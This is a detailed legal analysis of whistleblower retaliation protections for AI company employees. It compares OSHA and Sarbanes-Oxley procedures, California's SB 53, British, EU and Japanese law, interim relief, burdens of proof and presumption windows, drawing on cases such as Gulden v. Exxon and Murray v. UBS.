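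The 3,352 docketed cases were about 11 per cent more than the yearly average of 3,027 that Conn Maciel Carey calculated for 2018 to 2023. The firm also reports that OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025. OSHA's budget document, however, lists 114 staff for 2025 in one table and 141 in another, where a note describes the 2025 figure as actual. Both tables list 114 for 2026, so the staff shrank by about a fifth, but perhaps a year later than the firm reported.

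Despite this, OSHA's backlog of its oldest cases fell by 24 per cent in 2025, after it formed two special teams to investigate them and moved staff between regions. The average age of a pending investigation dropped from about 185 days to 151.

The 151-day figure is the average time that open cases have been pending so far, not the total wait a worker should expect. If all cases took equally long and arrived evenly through the year, the average open case would be halfway through, so an average age of 151 days would imply a total of 302 days. In practice, a few very old cases raise the average age, so a typical investigation could be much shorter than that.

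OSHA's last full averages are from fiscal 2018, when investigations took 284 days overall and those under the Occupational Safety and Health Act took 272, three times the 90 days the act allows. A later report by the Labor Department's inspector general, described in WorkCompCentral's *Staffing Continues to Plague OSHA*, found that the agency was still struggling to meet its statutory limits of 30, 60 or 90 days. OSHA may well be faster now than in 2018, but its 2025 figures don't suggest that it usually finishes a Sarbanes-Oxley investigation in 60 days.

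Some cases take far longer than these averages. In May 2024 Union Pacific dismissed a yardman in Arkansas who had stopped work because of nearby lightning. *OSHA Orders Railroad to Reinstate Fired Worker* (gHale, 2026) reported OSHA's order in his favor on 5 October 2026, some 28 months after the dismissal. The railroad safety law gives workers 180 days to file, so even if he filed on the last day, OSHA took about 22 months to reach its findings. Union Pacific could still ask for a hearing.

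The gains of 2025 may not last. OSHA planned to complete only 2,574 cases in fiscal 2026, a fifth fewer than the 3,245 it completed the year before. If it docketed 3,352 cases again, it would end the year with 778 more open cases than it started with. Its targets for the average age of pending cases, 260 days in 2026 and 185 in 2027, were also worse than the 151 days it had already achieved.

### The plan to split the caseload

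OSHA now enforces the whistleblower provisions of 25 laws. The Trump administration's budget for fiscal 2027 would leave it with only the Occupational Safety and Health Act and move the other 24, including Sarbanes-Oxley, to a new Office of Civil Rights elsewhere in the Labor Department. Thirty-eight of OSHA's 114 whistleblower posts would move with them.

OSHA argues that the other 24 laws have made its cases take much longer and that it would serve workers with safety complaints better without them. Richard Miller, a former labor policy director for House Democrats, expects workers with complaints under those 24 laws to be served worse. He predicted in Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* (2026) that cases sent to a smaller office with a fraction of the money "are going to rot".

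The 24 laws account for about 30 per cent of complaints, and a third of the staff would move with them, so the staffing figures alone do not support his claim. Conn Maciel Carey also thinks the split roughly matches the workload. But a tally of complaints counts a securities fraud case with thousands of internal documents the same as a dispute over a missing guard rail. The new office's 110 employees would also handle discrimination complaints inside the department and enforce federal contractors' duties to veterans and disabled workers, so a manager could move investigators off whistleblower cases when the other work became urgent.

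A worker whose complaint falls under two laws might have to deal with both offices. Suppose a data-centre technician reports that faulty cooling equipment endangers staff and that the company has hidden the repair costs from investors. The Occupational Safety and Health Act covers the danger to staff and Sarbanes-Oxley covers the hidden costs, but the department has not explained who would investigate. Filing with the wrong office should not make her miss a deadline, because both laws require her to file with the Secretary of Labor and do not specify an office.

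For the same reason, the administration may not need Congress's permission. OSHA handles Sarbanes-Oxley cases only because a Labor Secretary assigned them to it by order (Federal Register, 2002), and a later Secretary can reassign them. Labor lawyers told Bloomberg Law much the same about the other statutes. The Labor Department considered taking 18 laws away from OSHA in 2010, according to Common Dreams (2010), but OSHA kept them.

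The new office depends on funding that Congress has not approved. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reported on 24 November that the Senate had passed none of the twelve spending bills for fiscal 2027. A stopgap law was funding the government at roughly 2026 levels until 11 December. Funding was still unsettled on 4 December, according to National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026* (2026), and Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Senator Patty Murray, who is due to lead the Senate's spending committee, had promised to throw the president's budget "in the trash".

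In October, OSHA was still deciding cases under the railroad law, one of the 24 laws it would lose responsibility for enforcing. For now, a worker with a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint should file it with OSHA.

### Delays in California and Britain

California's Labor Commissioner investigates retaliation complaints under Labor Code section 1102.5 and many other state laws. The code gives the office one year to tell the worker its decision. A worker can go straight to court instead, but the office charges nothing and doesn't require her to have a lawyer.

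The office has had serious delays in its largest area of work, unpaid wages. The California State Auditor reported in May 2024 that the office's backlog of wage claims had grown from 22,000 to 47,000 in five years, and that it often took two years or longer to decide claims that by law it had to decide within 135 days. A separate unit handles retaliation, so these figures don't show how long a whistleblower would wait, but they do show that the same office has missed legal deadlines when it had too few staff. An engineer who can find a lawyer would probably do better in court, and one who files with the Commissioner should keep track of the three-year deadline for going to court.

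In Britain, a worker must contact Acas, the public conciliation service, before she can bring a tribunal claim. Conciliation can now last 12 weeks and pauses the six-month filing deadline, so she can file nearly nine months after her dismissal. Employment tribunals already had more than 40,000 individual claims open in spring 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice. Stevens & Bolton expect the longer deadline to bring more claims and make disputes last longer.

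### One dismissal, day by day

Suppose a listed AI company in California dismisses an engineer on Wednesday, 13 January 2027. She had reported that the company misled investors about its safety tests, broke its published safety framework, and had dangerous wiring in its test laboratory. She may have claims under Sarbanes-Oxley, California law and the Occupational Safety and Health Act. On the same day, the company dismisses a colleague in London for supporting her report.

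| Day | Date | What closes or opens | What she can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20 January 2027 | The London colleague's chance to apply for interim relief closes | Everything in the United States |
| 30 | 12 February 2027 | Her federal complaint about the wiring closes | File under Sarbanes-Oxley, complain to the Labor Commissioner, or sue in California |
| 180 | 12 July 2027 | Her Sarbanes-Oxley complaint closes, and so does her colleague's time to contact Acas | Complain to the Labor Commissioner or sue in California |
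| 360 | 8 January 2028 | If she filed with OSHA on day 180 and has no final decision, federal court opens | Complain to the Labor Commissioner for five more days, or sue in California until January 2030 |

After day 30, the engineer can still file a retaliation complaint over her wiring report with the Labor Commissioner, because California has its own ban on retaliation for workplace safety reports. In a state without such a ban, she would have no claim left for that report.

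She loses her Sarbanes-Oxley claim if she has not filed by day 180, which is 12 July. This deadline matters more to her than to most workers, because Congress voided arbitration clauses for Sarbanes-Oxley claims but not for her California claims. If she signed such a clause and misses the deadline, she will probably have to take her remaining claims to a private arbitrator.

A whistleblower who files early can sue in federal court sooner. If she complains to OSHA on day 7, she can sue there after day 187. If she waits until day 180, her complaint is still on time, but she can't sue until after day 360, almost six months later.

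### Whether longer deadlines help

Lengthening a filing deadline is a popular reform because it costs the government almost nothing. The extra time helps someone who has just lost her job. She may need weeks to find a lawyer who knows these laws, and she may not suspect retaliation until she learns months later that the company has filled the post it claimed to have abolished. A researcher negotiating severance may also hesitate to file against the company until the talks end.

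A longer deadline doesn't help a worker who files promptly and then waits two years, and it can even slow her case. Suppose an agency opens and closes 3,000 cases a year (the figures here are invented). If a longer deadline brings in 5 per cent more cases, or 150 a year, and the agency gets no new staff, it will have 600 extra cases open after four years. Those cases would take the whole office 73 days to close (600 ÷ 3,000 × 365), so everyone behind them in the queue would wait 73 days longer.

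Evidence also gets worse with time. Raymond Perez, a lawyer for employers, told Bloomberg Law in 2019 that OSHA might know of a complaint for months before it contacted the company, and by then it could be hard to find the worker's colleagues or supervisors for interviews. Employers use this to argue for short deadlines, with some justification, but it is equally an argument against agency delay. A company has the same trouble finding witnesses if a worker files on day 170 and the agency notifies it immediately as it does if the worker files on day 20 and the agency takes five months to notify it.

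The first few months of extra filing time probably help workers most. Extending a deadline from 30 days to 180 saves the claims of people who were still looking for a lawyer. Extending it from one year to three helps fewer people, because most who intend to file will have done so by then. Once workers have about 180 days, a legislature would probably help them more by paying for investigators or by adding a kick-out right where none exists. The kick-out right would cost the agency less, because every worker who moves a claim to court shortens the queue.

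OSHA acknowledges in its budget document that a large backlog could deter workers from reporting hazards or violations, because they fear the agency will take too long to investigate any retaliation. An AI engineer who knows she has 180 days to file a complaint may still say nothing because she has heard how long a colleague's case took.

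## Interim relief: keeping job and pay while the case runs

Interim relief is meant to let a worker keep her job and salary until her case ends, which makes a slow case far less harmful to her. Without it, she may win after two years and still have lost things that money can't easily replace.

Salary is the simplest loss to remedy, because a court can add it up later and award it with interest. Equity is harder because it vests in stages while a worker stays employed, so dismissal stops the vesting. Courts have not settled whether a worker who wins can recover the shares she would have received. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) puts self-reported median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity.

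Most working Americans also get health insurance through their employer. Federal law generally lets a dismissed employee stay on the company's plan for 18 months, but she may have to pay the whole premium, including the share her employer used to pay. A dismissed engineer on an H-1B work visa usually has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. If she wins her case two years later, she may already be living abroad. Gitau and colleagues want the pending federal AI bill to let such a worker stay and work for up to two years once she makes a credible showing that retaliation has put her status at risk. This permission would be renewable while her complaint is pending.

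Ordinary injunctions seldom protect a whistleblower's job and pay while the case runs. In Sampson v. Murray (1974), the US Supreme Court ruled that a temporary loss of income usually isn't the "irreparable" harm that an injunction requires, since the employer can repay the money later. Some legislatures have therefore made interim relief easier for whistleblowers to get.

| | California (SB 53) | US federal (Sarbanes-Oxley) | Britain |
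|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get an order | A covered employee with a case pending | A worker whose complaint OSHA upholds | An employee dismissed for whistleblowing |
| Deadline | None of its own | 180 days to complain; no separate application | Seven days after dismissal |
| Test | Reasonable cause to believe there was a violation | The same | Likely to succeed at the full hearing |
| What she gets | "Appropriate" relief, which can include her job | Her former job | Her job, or pay and benefits if the employer refuses |
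| When it ends | At a decision, or on a date the court sets | At a final decision, or when the case leaves the agency | At a decision or settlement |
| Does an appeal suspend it? | No | An objection doesn't, but a judge can | Not automatically |

### California: an easy test on paper

A safety researcher who brings a retaliation case under SB 53 can petition a superior court, the state's trial court, for interim relief at any time while the case is pending. Under the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the court "shall" grant appropriate relief if she shows that "reasonable cause exists to believe a violation has occurred". The court must also consider whether the retaliation will deter her colleagues from using their own rights when it decides whether an order is "just and proper".

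Employees outside the safety team, such as a sales engineer who reported a breach of law, can ask for the same relief if they sue under section 1102.5 (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1102.61*). Section 1102.62 repeats the tests in nearly the same words (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*). Workers who complain to the Labor Commissioner instead of suing have a parallel route under section 98.7, which also uses the "reasonable cause" test (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024).

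A temporary order lasts until a court or agency decides the case, or until a date the court sets. The court may then issue a longer injunction if that is "just and proper". Throughout, the employer may discipline or dismiss the worker for "conduct that is unrelated to the claim of the retaliation".

An appeal does not suspend the order. In California, an appeal normally pauses an injunction that requires someone to act, such as by rehiring a worker. Without this exception, a developer could keep a researcher out of her job just by appealing.

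The statute doesn't list what a court may order. Osten (2020), in *Offsetting the delays faced by victims of workplace retaliation*, reads it as allowing reinstatement, lost wages and a payment for the extra tax due on a lump sum. Osten represents employees, and the tax payment looks optimistic for a temporary order. Reinstatement is much easier to justify. He quotes a state Senate committee's 2017 warning, made while legislators were considering the general version of this remedy, that co-workers will stop reporting crime unless the punished worker is immediately reinstated or fully compensated.

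Neither statute defines "reasonable cause". Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, wrote in *Governor Brown Signs Bill to Significantly Alter California Retaliation Law* that it is a much lower burden than the one for any other kind of injunction. One Los Angeles judge's reasoning suggests that the standard may be harder to meet than the firm thought.

Patricia Kears, a human resources analyst at a public mental health authority, told its board in November 2022 that the authority was unlawfully deducting sign-on bonuses from departing workers' last pay. In February 2023, the authority put her on paid leave while an outside lawyer investigated her for insubordination and for opening and disclosing confidential personnel records. A court granted part of the temporary order she requested. Twenty-three days later, a tentative ruling, the draft decision that California judges often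 publish before a hearing, ended that order (Sirna, 2023, *Plaintiff Patricia Kears's Application for a Preliminary Injunction*).

Sirna found no controlling decision on what "reasonable cause" meant. He concluded that a worker must establish a basic case, which includes showing that her report more likely than not contributed to the employer's action. She doesn't have to show that she will probably win overall, as she would for an ordinary injunction. Kears failed because she hadn't linked her report to the leave.

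The ruling does not bind other judges, but if courts follow it, a worker will have to prove the hardest part of her case within weeks of losing her job, before the company has handed over its internal messages. Osten advises lawyers to gather evidence first and then petition, still well before trial. That is sound advice, but a dismissed engineer goes without pay while the evidence is gathered.

A bond could be another obstacle. California's general rules normally require someone who obtains a preliminary injunction to post a bond, which compensates the other side if the court later decides the injunction wasn't justified. SB 53 doesn't exempt whistleblowers from this requirement. If a judge set the bond at a year of an AI researcher's pay, many of the people the injunction is meant to help couldn't afford it.

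Perhaps for these reasons, few people seem to have sought interim relief. Osten described the general remedy in 2020 as "heavily unused", more than two years after it took effect, and found hardly any case law. The remedy can still help in negotiations, because a company that may have to take a worker back before trial has a reason to settle early. The company also has to reveal some of its defence when it opposes the worker's petition.

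### Federal orders that a company can ignore

If OSHA's investigation of a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint gives it reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated, OSHA must order the company to reinstate the worker, with back pay and damages. The worker doesn't apply for this interim relief. The company's objections suspend the payments but not the reinstatement, because under the statute they "shall not operate to stay any reinstatement remedy". The U.S. Department of Labor's *Acting Secretary of Labor's Brief as Amicus Curiae* (2023) explains that the company must ask an administrative law judge to suspend the reinstatement too.

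Lindsey Gulden and Damian Burch, two scientists who analysed Exxon Mobil's oil reserves, objected internally that an earnings statement overestimated the value of future production by about $20 billion. In September 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported similar allegations from unnamed current and former employees, and within three months Exxon fired both scientists. They complained to the Labor Department in February 2021. On 6 October 2022, about 20 months later, OSHA ordered Exxon to reinstate them, but the company refused (Phipps 2024, *Gulden v. Exxon Mobil Corporation*).

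The scientists asked a federal court in New Jersey to enforce the order. The court decided that it had no power to do so because the order was preliminary. The law lets workers go to court to enforce an order issued "under paragraph (3)", which deals with final orders, but preliminary orders appear in paragraph (2).

The U.S. Department of Labor argued that a preliminary order is issued under both paragraph (2) and paragraph (3), since paragraph (2) takes its list of remedies from paragraph (3). Otherwise, Congress would have required immediate reinstatement but let employers ignore the order. A company that ignored it would owe only the back pay and damages it would have owed anyway.

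The opposing argument is that Congress distinguished preliminary orders from final ones for a reason, and could sensibly have wanted courts to enforce only final orders. OSHA issues a preliminary order after an investigation, if it finds reasonable cause to believe retaliation took place. A final order follows a hearing and a finding that retaliation did take place.

When the Exxon case was decided in October 2024, no appeals court had settled whether courts can enforce OSHA's interim reinstatement orders. In Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies (2006), a three-judge Second Circuit panel split three ways. Judge Jacobs thought courts lacked the power. Judge Leval refused to enforce the order because OSHA had not given the employer a fair enough chance to respond, without deciding whether courts had the power. Judge Straub would have enforced it. The New Jersey court in the Exxon case nevertheless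 treated Bechtel as a ruling that courts lack the power, and most of the few trial courts to consider the question since 2006 have followed Bechtel, according to the National Law Review. A Tennessee court disagreed in 2010.

The Third Circuit didn't resolve the dispute either. After waiting more than three years for a final decision from the Labor Department, the scientists used their kick-out right to sue in federal court while the appeal was pending. The department then closed its case. Judge Phipps and one colleague held that the reinstatement order had ended with that case, which left nothing to enforce. By then, Exxon had defied the order for 635 days. Judge Freeman dissented on that point, because nothing in the statute makes a preliminary order lapse when a worker goes to court. But she agreed with Exxon that courts couldn't enforce the order, though she acknowledged that enforcement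 would serve the law's purpose.

Gulden and Burch gave up little, since Exxon had never obeyed the order. A worker whose employer did take her back would risk far more. She keeps her job if she stays with the Labor Department, but she may wait years for a ruling. Moving to federal court for a jury trial will probably end the order protecting her job. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative Review Board Decisions* describes the same rule in a trucking case, in which the department's tribunals lost jurisdiction once the worker filed in court.

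The department's enforcement rule, as posted on CustomsMobile and current to early 2026, still provides that a worker or the department can sue over a preliminary reinstatement order, but a judge doesn't have to accept that reading. Business groups have also argued, in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Supplemental Coalition Amicus Brief* (2024), that the department can't impose punitive sanctions of its own in these cases. If they are right about that and Exxon is right about the courts, a listed AI company could ignore an OSHA order to take back an engineer without paying anything extra.

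Congress has written stronger versions for other industries. The trucking law's enforcement clause refers to a part of the statute that covers both preliminary and final orders. In *Walsh v. Ahern Rentals, Inc* (2021), a federal judge in Nevada used that clause to make an equipment rental company take back a manager, Stephen Balint. Under the federal Mine Act, a miner can get her job back temporarily unless her complaint is frivolous, a test that is easier to meet than any in the table.

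Gitau and colleagues read the pending AI bill as giving relief only to workers who have already won their cases, and they suggest adding an injunction modelled on California's section 98.7. The wording they chose lets the Labor Commissioner ask a court for an order. If Congress copied it closely, an AI researcher would depend on an official to take up her case, whereas SB 53 lets her petition the court herself.

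### Britain: seven days to apply

An employee in Britain who believes her employer dismissed her for whistleblowing has seven days after her job ends to ask an employment tribunal for interim relief. She doesn't have to go through Acas conciliation first. The tribunal must hear the application quickly, and it usually relies on written statements and documents, without live witnesses.

A dismissed worker who applies for interim relief must show that she is "likely" to win at the full hearing. Tribunals have long interpreted this as a "pretty good chance", and the Employment Appeal Tribunal has said it means distinctly more than 51 per cent. She must meet that standard on every disputed part of the claim, including that her disclosure was the main reason for her dismissal. In California, a report need only have contributed to the dismissal.

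If an employee wins interim relief, the tribunal asks the employer whether it will take her back. An employer that refuses must keep paying her salary and benefits until the case ends. She generally keeps the money even if she loses the case. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend the order, though either side can ask the tribunal to alter it if circumstances change.

Continued pay is a practical answer to the problem Exxon exposed. A British company can keep a researcher out of the building, but it can't avoid paying her, and a debt is easier to enforce than an order to work with someone. But the remedy doesn't cover contractors, or employees who are demoted but not dismissed. Someone who spends her first week looking for a lawyer will probably miss the deadline. Employment lawyers also generally regard successful applications as rare.

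The longer tribunal deadline that arrived in October 2026 doesn't extend the seven days.

### The European Union: a right without a procedure

Article 21(6) of the Whistleblower Directive requires member states to give people access to remedies against retaliation, including interim relief until legal proceedings end, "in accordance with national law". Each country therefore decides the deadline, test, form and duration of an order. According to the directive's preamble, interim relief is needed because some forms of retaliation, such as dismissal, are hard to reverse after a long time and can ruin a person financially.

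Ireland, where OpenAI and Anthropic have offices, has a procedure like Britain's but with easier terms for workers. A worker has 21 days to apply to the Circuit Court. She must show substantial grounds for arguing that her employer punished her for a protected disclosure. Since 2023 she can apply over lesser punishments as well as dismissal. The court can order the employer to take her back or to keep paying her.

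Interim relief in France is mainly financial. A judge can make the employer pay an advance towards a whistleblower's legal costs, and towards her living expenses if her finances have seriously deteriorated because of her report. The judge can also let her keep the advance even if she loses. Germany's whistleblower law has no special interim procedure. A dismissed worker there usually has to win in the labour court before she can insist on returning to work during an appeal, unless her works council objected to the dismissal in time.

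The directive gives a researcher in Dublin and a researcher in Berlin the same right to interim relief, but only the Dublin researcher has a procedure designed for claiming it.

### Eighteen months with and without an order

Suppose a safety researcher earns $557,000 a year, the pay Anthropic engineers report, half in cash and half in equity. She receives about $23,200 a month of each, before tax. Her employer dismisses her the day after she reports a danger, and a court decides her case 18 months later. For simplicity, her equity vests monthly and the share price doesn't change.

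| During the 18 months | Cash received | Equity vested | Equity she must still claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order | $0 | $0 | $417,600 |
| An order puts her back at work after two months | $371,200 | $371,200 | $46,400 |
| The same order expires after month 12 | $232,000 | $232,000 | $185,600 |
| Paid leave after two months, with vesting stopped | $371,200 | $0 | $417,600 |

If her household spends $12,000 a month and she has $100,000 in savings, then without an order she runs out of money in the ninth month. The company's lawyers can probably estimate that date too. An offer of $150,000 in month eight would be less than a fifth of what she has at stake, but she might have to take it. If she gets an order after two months, she has spent $24,000 and can afford to wait for the ruling.

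A win at month 18 could restore the lost cash in every row. It is less certain to restore the equity, and an early order helps most there because it reduces the amount in dispute from $417,600 to $46,400. If she loses the case, the order makes an even greater difference, because it has given her 16 months of paid work that she would not otherwise have had.

A federal order would arrive after all this was over if it took as long as the one against Exxon, or the one gHale reported in the Union Pacific yardman's case.

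The row in which the order expires shows the risk of drafting an order with a fixed end date, which an order lasting until judgment avoids. SB 53 allows a court to set an end date, and a judge who expects a trial within a year may well choose 12 months. If the trial then slips by six months, the researcher loses $278,400 in pay and vesting over that period, when she most needs to hold out. She can ask for a further injunction, but she should do so before the first order runs out.

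### Access to model weights, and the employer who later wins

AI developers have a stronger objection to reinstatement than most employers, because they risk more than the friction a trucking company might face when it takes back a manager it distrusts. An angry researcher who returns with access to the developer's model weights could copy them, and the developer could never undo the theft.

This is a good reason to limit her access, but a weaker one for keeping her out of work. Taking a warning to the Attorney General doesn't suggest that she would steal anything, and much safety testing requires only sending a model questions and reading its answers. Since SB 53 calls for "appropriate" relief, a judge could order the developer to restore her job, pay and vesting while it withholds access to the weights. OSHA can similarly order "economic reinstatement", where a worker receives her old pay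 and benefits but stays away from the workplace.

The case is harder if the company says it dismissed her for a security breach. Kears's employer was investigating her over confidential records, and a developer could easily make a similar accusation against a researcher who had downloaded test results. SB 53 does not specify whether downloading them to support her report would be conduct "unrelated to the claim". A researcher would be wise to tell the Attorney General where the evidence is and to copy no more than she needs.

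Employers raised a broader version of this worry in 2017. The California Chamber of Commerce warned that a company might have to keep employing a worker who got an order and then harassed or threatened colleagues, possibly for the three years that some state investigations took. The current law's clause on unrelated conduct largely resolves that complaint. The chamber also objected that whistleblowers would get orders more easily than victims of stalking, who must show that they are likely to win. Whistleblowers do face a lower standard, although Sirna's reading of "reasonable cause" narrows the difference.

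An employer that obeys an order and later wins the case has still lost something. If the researcher went back to work, the company got 16 months of her labour for its money. If it paid her to stay at home, it got nothing in return, and in Britain it can't recover the money. The Employment Appeal Tribunal has given this as a reason for making the test hard to meet. The $371,200 is under 0.1 per cent of a large frontier developer's yearly revenue, but it might be a significant expense for a start-up.

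Judge Jacobs had a different concern in Bechtel, that a finding of reasonable cause was too tentative to enforce. He predicted that workers would be rehired and dismissed again in quick succession as their cases moved between stages. The Supreme Court had accepted a similar risk in Brock v. Roadway Express (1987), a trucking case. It allowed temporary reinstatement before a full hearing, provided the employer first had a fair chance to answer the evidence. The Court noted that protection would "lack practical effectiveness" if a driver had to wait for complete review before getting his job back.

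### Paid leave as a compromise

Paid leave seems to satisfy both sides. The researcher keeps her income and probably her health cover, and the company can keep her away from its models. Because she remains an employee, leave can also help with a visa, which a monthly payment after her employment ended would not do. She should check this with an immigration lawyer before she agrees to a long absence.

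The terms of the leave matter a great deal. In the example, leave without vesting gives her only half of what reinstatement would. A company can also use leave to defeat a request for a court order. Sirna accepted that putting Kears on paid leave could itself count as punishment, because it removed her from her post. But under the ordinary test for an injunction, he found that she would suffer little harm in the meantime because she still had her salary. An AI developer could likewise pay a researcher's base salary, let her vesting stop, and argue that she has no urgent need for a court's help.

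Paid leave also does nothing to reassure her colleagues. The Labor Department's review board has reasoned that reinstating a dismissed worker gives other employees "concrete evidence" that the law's protections are real. If she stays away, they may conclude the opposite, even if she is still being paid. A large developer can also easily afford half a million dollars a year to keep a critic off the team that decides whether a model is safe to release.

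Paid leave is reasonable when the company can identify a specific security risk and the researcher's vesting, insurance and visa status all continue. It is much less reasonable when she could do her job without access to the model weights. In that case, a court that reinstates her also keeps someone on the safety team who has shown that she will report a danger.

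## Proving that a dismissal was retaliation

Employers seldom write down that they are dismissing someone for making a report. A worker usually has to prove the connection from circumstantial evidence, such as how soon the dismissal followed her warning, while the company holds the messages that would show what its managers were thinking. Her chances therefore depend on how much the law requires each side to prove.

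### Two steps and two standards of proof

Under SB 53 (Labor Code section 1107.1(g)), a covered employee must first show that her report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the dismissal (a preponderance of the evidence). The developer must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons". Section 1102.6, which FindLaw reproduces, has nearly the same wording for employees who sue under section 1102.5, so a sales engineer who reported a breach of law has the same burden as a safety researcher.

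California judges tell juries that clear and convincing evidence must make a fact highly probable. Suppose a jury sees a 60 per cent chance that an engineer's report contributed to her dismissal, and a 60 per cent chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway for missing deadlines. She wins, because she needs only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, while the company needs clear and convincing evidence. If the company also needed only a preponderance, she would lose on the same evidence.

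The company must also prove that it would have dismissed the worker "anyway at that time", according to the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 4604. Affirmative Defense* (2025). A developer can't justify firing an engineer the week after her report by showing that it would probably have let her go in the next year's layoffs.

Until 2022 many judges ignored section 1102.6 and applied an older test from a discrimination case, McDonnell Douglas v. Green (1973). Under that test the worker presented a basic case of retaliation, the employer gave a legitimate reason for the dismissal, and the worker then had to prove that this reason was a pretext. Someone with a patchy work record often lost at the last step, because the employer's reason was at least partly true.

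Wallen Lawson managed a sales territory for the paint maker PPG. He missed many of his monthly targets and was put on a performance plan in spring 2017. According to Lawson, his supervisor began ordering him that spring to tint slow-selling paint the wrong shade, so that the retailer Lowe's would have to sell it cheaply and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's ethics hotline. The supervisor kept overseeing his evaluations and some months later recommended firing him, and PPG did.

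A federal judge ended Lawson's case against PPG before trial because Lawson couldn't show that the company's complaints about his performance were a pretext. The California Supreme Court unanimously rejected that test. Kruger (2022) explained in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc* that an employer can have a genuine reason for a dismissal and still be liable if retaliation was another reason. The same rule applies when an employer asks a judge to end the case before trial. Otherwise a worker who couldn't show that retaliation was in effect the only reason might never reach a jury.

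### How much the report must have mattered

Sarbanes-Oxley borrows the same two steps from an aviation safety law. Trevor Murray has spent more than a decade in litigation with the bank UBS, much of it about what the first step requires.

Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for UBS and had to certify that it was independent. According to his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), he told his supervisor in December 2011 that the trading desk was illegally pressing him to skew his research. The supervisor, who had just given him a glowing review, then recommended that UBS remove Murray or move him to a job that didn't require certification. UBS fired him less than two months after his complaint. It said its reasons were financial and denied that he had reported any pressure.

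A jury found for Murray, but in 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jury to look for retaliatory intent. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), holding that a whistleblower doesn't have to prove intent in the sense of hostility. A manager who likes an engineer and is sorry to lose her still breaks the law if he dismisses her because of her report.

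Justice Alito added, in a concurring opinion quoted by the law firm Ogletree, that the worker must still show her report was "a reason for the adverse decision". The California court wrote in Lawson that section 1102.6 does require retaliatory intent. The court probably meant the same thing as Alito, since it let workers win even when the employer also had legitimate reasons.

Murray lost his verdict again in February 2025, when the Second Circuit ruled two to one that the trial judge had defined "contributing factor" too loosely. The judge had told the jury it meant a factor that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him, but the Second Circuit held that a report "must actually cause or help cause" the dismissal (Claims Journal, 2025). UBS no longer owed the $903,300 verdict or $1.77 million in legal costs. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again on 24 November 2025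 (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2025), leaving Murray facing a new trial almost 14 years after his dismissal.

Murray's jurors had asked the judge whether it would count if someone at UBS had contributed "inactively", by not fighting for him. Under the looser of the two definitions, a manager's reluctance to defend a whistleblower could be enough, while under the stricter one the jury would have to find that the reluctance helped to bring about the dismissal.

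The Second Circuit also held that a worker can't prove her case just by showing that the employer knew of her report and punished her soon afterwards. Murray's lawyers counted eight other federal appeals courts that use the looser definition, and most of those courts treat close timing as enough. One of the eight is the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. The count comes from one side of the case, but the Second Circuit acknowledged that other courts had used the wording it rejected.

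In Lawson, California's Supreme Court quoted the looser definition without objection, so state courts will probably apply it to SB 53 too. An engineer who sues a publicly traded AI company under Sarbanes-Oxley in New York must prove more.

### Presumption windows

*Senate Bill No. 497* (California Legislature, 2023), which took effect in January 2024, made the first step easier for some workers in California. It created a presumption that a dismissal within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation.

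The bill put this presumption in California's equal-pay law and in section 98.6, a general ban on retaliation, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497* (2023) ties it to the same two provisions. The bill's text doesn't add it to section 1102.5, although Employment Law Worldview's *Amendments to California Anti-Retaliation Laws Facilitate Employee Lawsuits* says it applies there too. This may make little difference to someone who reports a breach of law, because section 98.6 also covers conduct described in the chapter of the Labor Code that contains section 1102.5 (Chapter 5 of Division 2, Part 3). She should claim under both sections.

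SB 53's whistleblower rules are in a new Chapter 5.1, which section 98.6 does not mention. A safety researcher who warns only of a catastrophic danger therefore probably cannot claim the 90-day presumption, even though SB 53 was written to protect people like her. If she also reports that the company has departed from its published safety framework, she is reporting a breach of law and can claim the presumption.

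It is also unclear how strong the presumption is. California law recognises two kinds of presumption. One disappears once the opposing party produces contrary evidence, and the other stays until that party disproves the presumed fact. SB 497 doesn't specify which kind it created. If it created the first kind, a manager's statement that the engineer was underperforming could be enough to remove the presumption.

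Amendments to Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act took effect on 1 December 2026 (Baker McKenzie, *Japan 2026 Guidelines Update for Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2026). Courts in civil cases now presume that a dismissal or disciplinary measure within a year of a report is retaliation (Vanguard Lawyers Tokyo, *Looking Ahead*). If the worker reported to an outside body, the year starts on the day her employer learned of the report. The act also prohibits retaliatory transfers, but the presumption doesn't cover them (Vanguard Lawyers Tokyo, *Changes to Whistleblower Protection Act Approved*, 2025). The act protects only reports about breaches of listed laws, so a warning about a lawful but dangerous model may not qualify.

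Article 21(5) of the EU's Whistleblower Directive presumes retaliation once a worker shows that she made a protected report and suffered harm, however much time passed between the two. The employer must then prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds".

| Law | When a court presumes retaliation | Punishments covered |
|---|---|---|
| California, report of a breach (section 98.6) | Within 90 days of the report | Any adverse action |
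| California, report of a danger only (SB 53) | Probably never | None |
| US federal (Sarbanes-Oxley) | Never, though timing is evidence | None |
| Japan | Within one year | Dismissal and discipline |
| EU directive | At any time | Any harm connected with work |

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco reports a breach on 1 February 2027. The window for presuming retaliation closes on 2 May, and the company dismisses her on 3 May. She has lost the presumption, but a dismissal after 91 days is practically as suggestive of retaliation as one after 89, and a jury may find it suspicious that the company dismissed her the day after the window closed.

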